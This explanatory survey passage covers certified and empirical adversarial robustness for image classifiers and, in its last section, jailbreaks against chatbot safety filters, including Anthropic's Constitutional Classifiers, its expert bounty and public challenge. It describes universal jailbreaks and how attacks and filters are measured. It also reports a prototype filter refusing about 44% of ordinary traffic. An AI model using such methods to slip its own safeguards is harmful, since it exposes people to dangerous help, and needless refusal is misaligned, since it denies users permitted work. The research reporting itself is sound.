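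Certification takes much more computation than prediction. It took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. *RRISE* (2026), which looks for a way to avoid this sampling for each new image, estimates that certifying all 50,000 would take over 1,500 processor-hours.

### From 49% to about 70% on ImageNet

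The first results were modest, but no other certified defense worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 49% of the photographs with a certificate. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right.

The next large gain came from the components that DiffPure uses. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) added noise to each image, removed it with a publicly available diffusion model and labeled the result with a publicly available classifier. The theorem allows any base classifier, so they could treat the diffusion model and classifier together as f. The certificate comes from counting votes, so masked gradients can't inflate it as they can inflate robustness estimates based on attacks, such as DiffPure's.

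They also ran the diffusion model for only one step. The usual many steps gave sharper pictures but tended to invent details and sometimes turned the object into something else. One step gave a blurrier picture that the classifier recognized more often, although a newer, deterministic many-step process later did better than one step in their tests. Even with one step, the system processed only 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 noisy copies of one test image take about two minutes.

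The classifier's additional training data explains little of the improvement over the 43% that Cohen and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. The best version, with a classifier first trained on a larger collection of photographs, certified 65.5% of images at that radius. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the figure was 63.8%. Both classifiers had extra training on denoised images.

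Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) extended this extra training in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A diffusion model removes noise imperfectly, so the classifier sees images that differ from its training data. They searched for the noise that causes the most harmful errors, then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

| l2 radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
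|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |
| Images tested | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |

The last column contains the highest scores, but with 100 images the 95% confidence interval for 74% runs from about 65% to 83%, so it isn't clear that this defense beats the earlier 71.1% at a radius of 0.5. Diffusion-based smoothing as a whole still seems to lead on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster, but reports that the diffusion-based methods certify more images.

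### What an l2 radius means for an l∞ bound

These radii are small when the attacker may change every pixel. An l∞ change of ε has an l2 length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of color values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so √d is about 55.4. A certificate with an l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only to l∞ changes of up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. Covering the usual l∞ bound of 8/255 would require an l2 radius of about 1.74.

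At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.74 requires f to give the same label to at least 99.97% of the noisy copies. Few images are likely to meet that standard. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, and the share at 1.74 must be lower.

For larger images, the same l2 radius converts to a smaller l∞ bound. An ImageNet photograph in these tests has 150,528 color values, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees an l∞ bound of only a third of one brightness step. The same radius also covers larger changes to fewer values, such as a change of 12 brightness steps to each of 100 values.

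This difference is easy to overlook when both numbers appear in the same paper. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, lists accuracy under l∞ attacks beside certified accuracy at the numerically equal l2 radius, but correctly warns that the l2 certificates do not cover all the l∞ attacks.

### Verifying the network itself

Other methods prove robustness by analyzing the network's computations. Their certificates are deterministic, with no sampling and no 0.1% chance of error, and many apply directly to l∞ changes.

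An exact solver finds the smallest lead the correct class can have over any other class within the perturbation set. If that lead is positive, the image is safe, and if it is negative, the solver has found an adversarial example. Computing interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each unit could take, layer by layer, requires less computation. These bounds can prove that an image is safe but not that it is unsafe, because the intervals are often too wide.

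A small example shows the difference. Suppose two inputs can each lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the network gives a wrong class the score

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU is at most 0.2, and the interval method puts the highest possible score at 0.4. But the two differences can't both be positive, so the score never exceeds 0.2. If the correct class always scores 0.3, the input is safe, but the interval method can't prove it. An exact solver can, by considering x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately and finding a maximum of 0.2 in each case. But the number of cases grows quickly in larger networks. As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and even networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

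A third approach limits how quickly the network's outputs can change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced SortNet, in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. Each unit ensures this by sorting its inputs and taking a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. An attacker with an l∞ bound of ε can then raise one score by at most ε and lower another by at most ε, so the prediction cannot change if the top score leads by more than 2ε, or about 0.063 at ε = 8/255.

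The same paper compares the three approaches on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 network | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver (COLT) | 60.5% | 27.5% | 51.7% | About 28 hours |
| Interval bounds | 52.85% | 34.97% | 48.94% | 4 seconds |
| SortNet | 56.67% | 40.39% | 54.84% | 8 seconds |

The exact solver did best at the small bound and worst at the large one. Randomized smoothing is also competitive at 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, which covers every l∞ change of 2/255 because such a change has an l2 length of at most 0.43. That accuracy is higher than any figure in the 2/255 column, though newer deterministic methods may have caught up.

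Deterministic methods can now handle much larger networks if the networks are designed to make the proof easy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built networks with one and two billion parameters from operations that never increase the l2 distance between two images. Many of them are rotations, which leave distances unchanged. The larger network certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1.0, about 8 points more than the previous best network of this type. That is far below the 54.3% from smoothing, but each certificate needs only one run of the network, while smoothing needs thousands.

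### The gap at 8/255

MeanSparse has the highest measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ bound of 8/255, at 75.28%. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% dates from 2022 but may still be the record, or close to it. The best student network from Melis and colleagues (2026) reached 35.84%. The best measured score is therefore about 35 percentage points higher than the best certified score.

Most of that gap comes from comparing different networks, since SortNet's own accuracy under PGD is 41.50%, only about one point above its certified score. But someone who chose SortNet for its guarantee would get wrong answers on about 45% of unaltered images, while MeanSparse misclassifies about 25% under AutoAttack, the standard attack.

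De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains why researchers can't simply certify the better networks. Verifiers fail to finish in a reasonable time on adversarially trained networks, so developers have to train a network specifically to be verifiable. The early methods trained on interval bounds alone, which made proofs easy but lowered clean accuracy. Newer methods train on a mixture:

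(1 − α) · lead under attack + α · lead guaranteed by interval bounds

Here "lead" means the correct class's score minus another class's score. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and α = 1 gives training on the bounds alone. De Palma also trains the network to imitate the internal values of an adversarially trained teacher, as Melis and colleagues do in a similar method. Both kinds of distillation help, but Melis and colleagues use networks with only seven layers, and the best certified networks remain less accurate than the best adversarially trained ones.

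### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same near an image, but not that the answer is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used this distinction to produce altered images that look natural but get the wrong label and a certificate for it.

Their Shadow Attack makes changes far larger than the certified radius but hard for people to notice. It penalizes changes to the average color, abrupt differences between neighboring pixels and unequal changes to the red, green and blue values, without setting a fixed limit on the l2 or l∞ size. The changes mostly look like soft light or shade. To fool a smoothed classifier, the attack pushes 400 noisy copies of the image toward the same wrong class at once, because strong agreement among the copies produces a large certified radius.

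On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet with the same σ, the altered images had a smaller average radius than natural images, 0.38 compared with 0.61. This doesn't support Ghiasi and colleagues' claim that their images got larger radii on average across all settings. They tried only ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets, so a fuller search might have found images with larger radii.

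The attack also worked against networks certified with interval bounds. At 8/255, the bounds certified a wrong label for about 33% of the attacked images and a correct label for only about 28% of natural images.

The attack doesn't contradict the proofs, because it moves outside the radius that the original image's certificate covers. But it does mean that a large radius can't be treated as a sign that an incoming image is genuine. Certificates can also help an attacker, since they show at least how far away the nearest adversarial example must be. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information to reduce the median size of the change by more than 10% compared with similar attacks.

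### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻⁸ equals 1, so rounding can erase a lead of 10⁻⁸. Rounding errors in the verifier may also make the reported radius slightly too large.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that attackers can exploit these errors. Its search found adversarial inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified neural networks, where none should exist. Rounding errors are small, so these inputs probably lie very close to the edge of the certified region, but they still invalidate the guarantee.

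The proposed remedy rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always lies between them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) applies a related idea to networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. It calculates how far rounding could move the outputs at any input within ε, then requires a correspondingly larger lead. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly on the models tested, except those for CIFAR-10.

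Randomized smoothing avoids part of the problem. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, so rounding errors inside the network don't invalidate the guarantee. But the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### Images outside the test set

Certified accuracy may not carry over to images unlike those in the test set. Suppose a classifier certified on clear photographs is used on pictures taken in thick fog. It can still compute a radius for each picture, and its answer will still be constant within that radius. But it may label every noisy copy of a foggy truck "wall" and report a large radius for that answer. Certified accuracy in fog could be far below the published figure, and detecting the drop would require labeled foggy pictures.

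A certificate can also cover inputs that should get a different answer. For example, some certified digit classifiers guarantee the same answer even after the image has been altered to show a different digit.

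## Digit classifiers facing changes they were not trained for

No attack on the public leaderboard has reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues below 88.00%. That figure applies only to attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may instead rewrite 12 of the 784 pixels can make the same network misclassify every digit. Even within the 0.3 limit, some changes turn one digit into another, and a network that keeps its original answer is then wrong.

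### Twelve pixels

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked this network and an ordinary one under three different limits:

| Permitted change | Ordinary network | l∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 (l∞) | 0% | 88% |
| Euclidean length up to 1.5 (l2) | 8% | 35% |
| 12 pixels, to any value | 19% | 0% |

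Adversarial training helped greatly under the l∞ limit and somewhat under the l2 limit, but it made the network less robust when a few pixels could take any value. Changing four pixels was enough to make the adversarially trained network misclassify the median digit, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 8.4, far above the l2 limit of 1.5. The network therefore withstands long changes spread thinly over the image but often fails on much shorter ones concentrated in a few places.

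Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the cause in the network's first layer. Most MNIST pixels are pure black (0) or pure white (1), and the layer has learned filters that compute

ReLU( a(x − 0.3) )

for a pixel value x and a positive constant a. The result is zero until x exceeds 0.3. An l∞ attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so the filter stays off. An attacker who can set the pixel to 1 turns it fully on.

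These filters also mask gradients. A black pixel lies on the flat part of the ReLU, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise past 0.3. On a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained in the same way, accuracy was 78.1% under PGD with an l2 limit of 2, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients.

Schott and colleagues describe the network as overfitted to the l∞ bound. Tramèr and Boneh call that somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what Mądry and colleagues trained it to do. Their objection seems right, but anyone who took "robust" to cover altered digits in general would have been misled.

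Even under l∞, the ranking of defenses depends on the exact limit. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white and then checks which of ten generative models, one per digit, best explains the image. At a limit of 0.3 it scored 77%, well below the adversarially trained network's 88%. But the median change needed to fool it was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the network, so at a limit of 0.35 it would have scored much higher than the network.

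### Shifts and rotations

Moving a digit by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it turns many black pixels white and many white pixels black, so the result lies far outside any small l∞ or l2 bound. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the adversary shift an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. With only three numbers to vary, they could try all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles on each image.

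| MNIST | Ordinary network | l∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.31% | 98.65% |
| Worst rotation | 70.98% | 72.03% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 34.13% |
| Worst combination | 26.02% | 1.20% |

Because the search tries every combination, the last row gives the true adversarial accuracy for this grid, a figure rarely available for a neural network. A gradient attack on the same three numbers did very badly, leaving the l∞-trained network with 81.23% accuracy. Even trying ten random combinations worked better, reducing accuracy to 51.18%. The gradient search gets stuck because the loss has flat stretches and low peaks as a digit moves.

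In this experiment, l∞ training made the network far more sensitive to shifts and had almost no effect on rotations. On CIFAR-10 it did no such harm, and accuracy under the worst combination of shift and rotation was 6.02% for an l∞-trained network and 2.80% for an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues got much better results by training networks on the worst of ten random shifts and rotations of each image, which raised accuracy under the full grid to 97.32% on MNIST and 69.17% on CIFAR-10.

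### Training for several kinds of change at once

An obvious remedy is to train against every kind of change that matters. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this, both of which run one attack of each kind on every training image. The "max" strategy trains on the altered image with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

They tested the resulting networks on 1,000 digits with an l∞ limit of 0.3, an l2 limit of 2 and an l1 limit of 10. (The l1 size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.) In the last column, an image counts as correct only if it survives all the attacks:

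| Trained against | l∞ | l1 | l2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "avg" | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The best network reached 52.4% in the last column. A single network could have reached 71.8%, the lowest of the three specialists' scores, if robustness to one kind of change did not reduce robustness to the others. Gradient masking explains part of the gap. The combined networks learned the same thresholds as the l∞ network, and these stopped the gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks during training but not attacks that don't use gradients.

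The true figures may be even lower. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts could reduce the measured figures, although Tramèr and Boneh report using 40 restarts for their main gradient attacks on digits and 20 on CIFAR-10.

Pixel changes and spatial changes were easier to combine. A network trained for both l∞ changes and the shifts and rotations above correctly classified 83.8% of digits under the worse of the two, compared with a possible 91.4%. But an attacker can also mix them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Such mixtures lowered accuracy to 62.6%, so the network misclassified some digits that it had classified correctly under either kind of change alone. On CIFAR-10, mixtures lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

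### Why two kinds of change can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that for some data, no classifier can do well against two kinds of change. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class label, and d weak features. Each weak feature is noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a tiny amount η toward the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

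An l∞ attacker with a bound of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature so that together they indicate the other class, but it can barely change the strong feature. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can barely change the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 200.

An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be a +1 input after the l∞ attack or a −1 input after the l1 attack, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the input. Any answer is wrong in one of them. The classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing. A similar theorem covers l∞ changes and small shifts, because a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

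The theorems apply to invented data, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that real images behave the same way. In most of their experiments, training for several kinds of change lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training for one. Real images evidently contain some features that withstand both kinds of change, but not enough to remove the conflict.

### Few-pixel attacks on leaderboard models

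Networks for photographs have the same weakness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) introduces an attack that may set a few pixels to any value. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap in and which extreme values to give them, then keeps the swap only if the network's actual loss moves in the attacker's favor. This check matters because a full change to one pixel is too large for the gradient to predict well. Without the check, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

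The paper's tests on CIFAR-10 allowed changes to 20 of the 1,024 pixels. These are the results when an image counts as correct only if it survives both the new attack and the three attacks in the previous standard test:

| Networks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Five l∞-robust networks from RobustBench | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| Four l2-robust networks from RobustBench | 3.9% to 11.1% |
| Two networks trained on few-pixel attacks | 31.9% and 56.3% |

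Cui's network, one of the l∞-robust ones, scores 67.73% under AutoAttack but kept 2.9% here. An ordinary network fell to 0.1% with only ten pixels changed, so l∞ and l2 training probably gave a little protection, but far less than training on the kind of change being tested.

### When people see another digit

A large enough change alters the correct answer as well as the pixels. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an altered image in which people see a new class while the classifier keeps its old answer. They tried to make such images from 100 MNIST test digits:

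1. Take training images of other digits and slightly rotate, shift, slant and resize them.
2. Choose one that lies close to the test image, preferring pairs of digits that blend well. A 1, for example, always got a 4 or a 7.
3. Move each pixel of the test image toward the chosen image, by at most ε.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

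| Bound | Automatic changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A separate method that rewrote about 25 pixels per image succeeded on 55% of the digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically at that bound, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof behind the certificate is valid, but the correct label for these images had changed.

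Adversarial training made this problem worse. Of the 21 automatically generated images at ε = 0.3 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network's labels matched those answers on a third, and the labels from Mądry and colleagues' network matched on none. This is a small sample, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained several networks with different bounds and found that agreement with people fell as the bound grew.

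These results limit the adversarial accuracy of any classifier that always gives the answer most people would give. At ε = 0.3, it would be marked wrong on the 21 digits that a permitted change turns into something else, so its adversarial accuracy would be at most 79%, give or take about eight points because the sample is small. At ε = 0.4, judging by the images altered by hand, that maximum would be about 12%. The networks that scored 88.00% and 87% apparently exceed these limits because they don't respond to differences that people notice. The effect is probably much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%.

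A classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white shows how a network can be too robust. If a digit is pure black and white, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so the classifier's answer can't change. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the black background around it from 0 to 0.4. Rounding restores the stroke completely, even though people may overlook it in the altered image.

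### The gray square and a proposed repair

At ε = 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same plain gray square. A classifier gives that square one answer, which is right only for images of one digit. True adversarial accuracy is therefore at most the share of the most common digit, about 11% of the MNIST test set.

If no pixel differs by more than 2ε between two images, the sets of images within ε of each overlap. Two different digits in pure black and white always differ by 1 at some pixel, so their sets don't overlap at any ε below 0.5. The dataset contains few of the gray, in-between digits whose sets would overlap, so a network can score 87% at ε = 0.4.

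One proposed repair is to end each image's perturbation set where another training image becomes closer. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with a class A image at 0.2 and a class B image at 0.8, and ε is 0.4. The ordinary sets run from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1, so they overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, where no classifier can be right on both. With the repair, the sets meet at 0.5 and don't overlap, however large ε is.

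But the new definition rewards a rather poor classifier. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training image, is right throughout every such set, so it gets a perfect score on the training data. In tests by Schott and colleagues, a classifier of this kind misclassified 3.1% of unaltered test digits, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary network. The new definition also still measures closeness in pixels, and a 3 shifted sideways may be closer to some 5 than to the original 3.

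A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always place images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Anyone who had it could keep one example of each digit and classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

### Whether robustness to small changes matters

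Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and people who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen. The researchers looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change to a given input and found no compelling example. An attacker can knock over a stop sign more easily than alter it in the way papers often describe, and doing so needs no knowledge of machine learning.

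An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Adversarial training usually helps this attacker, because it lowers clean accuracy.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network with changes that leave the digit readable. When they altered only background pixels at least three steps from any bright pixel, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries and required no access to the network's parameters.

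Carlini and colleagues gave the usual reply, that a classifier can't be robust to realistic changes unless it is also robust to small ones. If an attacker's options include every change too small to notice, the classifier's accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than its accuracy against the small changes alone. Tramèr and colleagues, who otherwise criticize fixed bounds, agree that a classifier should resist changes nobody can see.

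Small changes are also easy to score. If a change is too small to alter the correct label, a program can test millions of altered images without anyone looking at them. According to a 2018 paper by Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, Goodfellow and other coauthors originally meant this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. The paper concludes that the solutions haven't carried over.

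Goodfellow disagrees with part of that paper. He argues that errors matter more if an attacker can find and repeat them easily, and that developers should weigh clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy according to how often they expect attacks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and an ordinary network scored 95.2%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 44.03% under the strongest attack on the leaderboard. If the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image, the adversarially trained one is more accurate overall only when more than about 15% of inputs come from attackers.

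The argument from necessity holds as long as changes within the l∞ bound leave the correct label the same. This is mostly true for photographs at a bound of 8/255, but often false for digits at 0.3. Even when it is true, a higher l∞ score doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier handles other changes better, and l∞ training made classifiers worse at recognizing shifted digits.

Testers can also measure robustness without limiting the size of the changes, though less thoroughly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers under changes such as colored geometric masks laid over photographs. To check that the objects were still recognizable, they asked six people to sort masked photographs into ten classes. The average score stayed above 93% even with the most opaque masks. Training a network on masked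 images protected it against masks with new shapes but not against masks with new colors. But the masks followed fixed rules, and Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for the worst mask for each image, so an attacker who did would probably cause more errors.

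## Filters that guard language models: robustness without a fixed set of changes

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to answer anyway. Some companies also add filters, which are classifiers that check the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both, and block anything they classify as harmful. An attacker facing such a filter may write anything, because there is no original image to stay close to.

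### Which parts of the definition fail

Researchers usually bound the changes to an image because large ones alter its correct label, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this reason doesn't apply to filters that guard language models. A chatbot should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the user writes, so the perturbation set contains every possible text. For any one piece of dangerous information, the filter either withstands all texts or fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. True adversarial accuracy is therefore probably close to zero for most or all chatbots in use, which makes it nearly useless for comparing them.

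The correct label is also unclear. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, but the harm in an answer depends on how detailed and accurate it is, and on whether the reader could easily find it elsewhere. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek in 2026 that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The company replied that some of the answers hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Readers who agree on what such an answer says could still disagree about whether the safeguards had failed.

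Most testers use another language model to judge which answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this can favor some defenses. A filter that resembles the grading model blocks the answers the grader would count as harmful and lets through the harmful ones the grader would miss. Such a filter could get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

Finally, text is hard to optimize. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one step, but no word is one small step away from another, so a gradient doesn't translate directly into a permitted change. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks typically succeeded on far fewer than 100% of requests, even against undefended models, and that skilled people did better. AI agents have since devised stronger attack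 algorithms, so the gap may have narrowed. Testers therefore can't check an attack on text by removing its bound, as they do with images, because it already has no bound and often fails anyway.

### What testers report instead

The most common figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack. It depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes and how they combine them.

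Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight models with downloadable parameters 264 test prompts, first as written and then reworded using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to an average of 18.65% across eleven techniques. An attacker who tried all eleven on each prompt would probably get unsafe replies to a larger share of prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the share of prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks, which is equivalent to combining attacks image by image when testing an image classifier.

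Three of the larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. This can happen because the test under attack uses only rewritten versions of the original prompts. A model may fail to understand a rewritten prompt, or may refuse it because it looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues also found that the language models they used as graders tended to label safe replies as unsafe.

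They keep their attacks secret, partly to make it harder for developers to fit their models to the test. But this also means that only approved auditors and researchers can check the attacks for mistakes. AutoAttack's designers, by contrast, published everything.

A filter's attack success rate means little without the share of harmless requests it blocks, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. An image classifier can't get a perfect score by always answering "cat", because it would be wrong about every dog.

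The third common figure is the number of hours experts spent trying to break the system. It substitutes for the thorough automatic search that testers can run on images.

### How Anthropic trained its filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic built for its own model, Claude, and report all three figures. The filters learn from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about which kinds of content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Training has four steps:

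1. A language model that hasn't learned to refuse writes requests and replies for every category in the constitution.
2. Other programs multiply these examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model writes additional attacks, based on descriptions of known techniques.
4. Anthropic adds a large collection of harmless texts and trains two classifiers on the result, one for users' messages and one for Claude's replies.

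If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data. The method resembles adversarial training because the filters learn from attacks. But Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst image against the current network at every training step, and this method has no equivalent search for text. Its training data contain only the attacks that a person or a language model thought of.

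The filter for replies has to work while Claude is still writing, because it can't take back what the user has already seen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if this probability exceeds a threshold.

### The expert bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They knew how the system was built. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, in this case one strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions on a list about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without expert knowledge would need reliable help with many steps.

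A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a version of Claude without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical unguarded answer. None of the participants' 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded answer, no report succeeded on more than five questions. Measured robustness therefore depends on the standard for a harmful answer, much as it depends on ε for images.

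Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They caution that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with self-reported hours, and they usually cite "over 3,000 hours". An apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from an error in how Anthropic had connected the filters to Claude. An attacker could exploit such an error too, so it makes sense to test the whole system and not just its classifiers.

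The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic had deliberately favored robustness over usefulness. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter can withstand a lot of expert effort, but it did not show that a usable filter can.

To estimate how much protection such a filter gives, Sharma and colleagues modeled a weapons project as a series of steps. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, because the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions over all reports combined. For a project with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, but a universal jailbreak would give whoever finds it nearly every answer, so the model is of little use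 for estimating the risk from one.

### The usable version and the public challenge

Anthropic then built a less strict version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues tested it on machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques that the training data had left out:

| | Claude alone | Claude with filters |
|---|---|---|
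| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | over 95% |
| Additional refusals in ordinary use | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

The 95% figure is accuracy against a fixed set of attacks, and it depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. Claude without filters gave harmful answers to 86% of these attempts. On a sample of prompts from the expert bounty, a version of Claude without filters gave harmful answers to only about 14%. This is probably mainly because Sharma and colleagues had removed attempts from the first set if they didn't work on an unguarded model, while many bounty participants had changed the questions so much that even a model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer. Both figures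 are correct for their own sets, but neither measures Claude's robustness in general.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot with filters meant to block questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in one week and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot. Nobody got answers to all eight of the challenge's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

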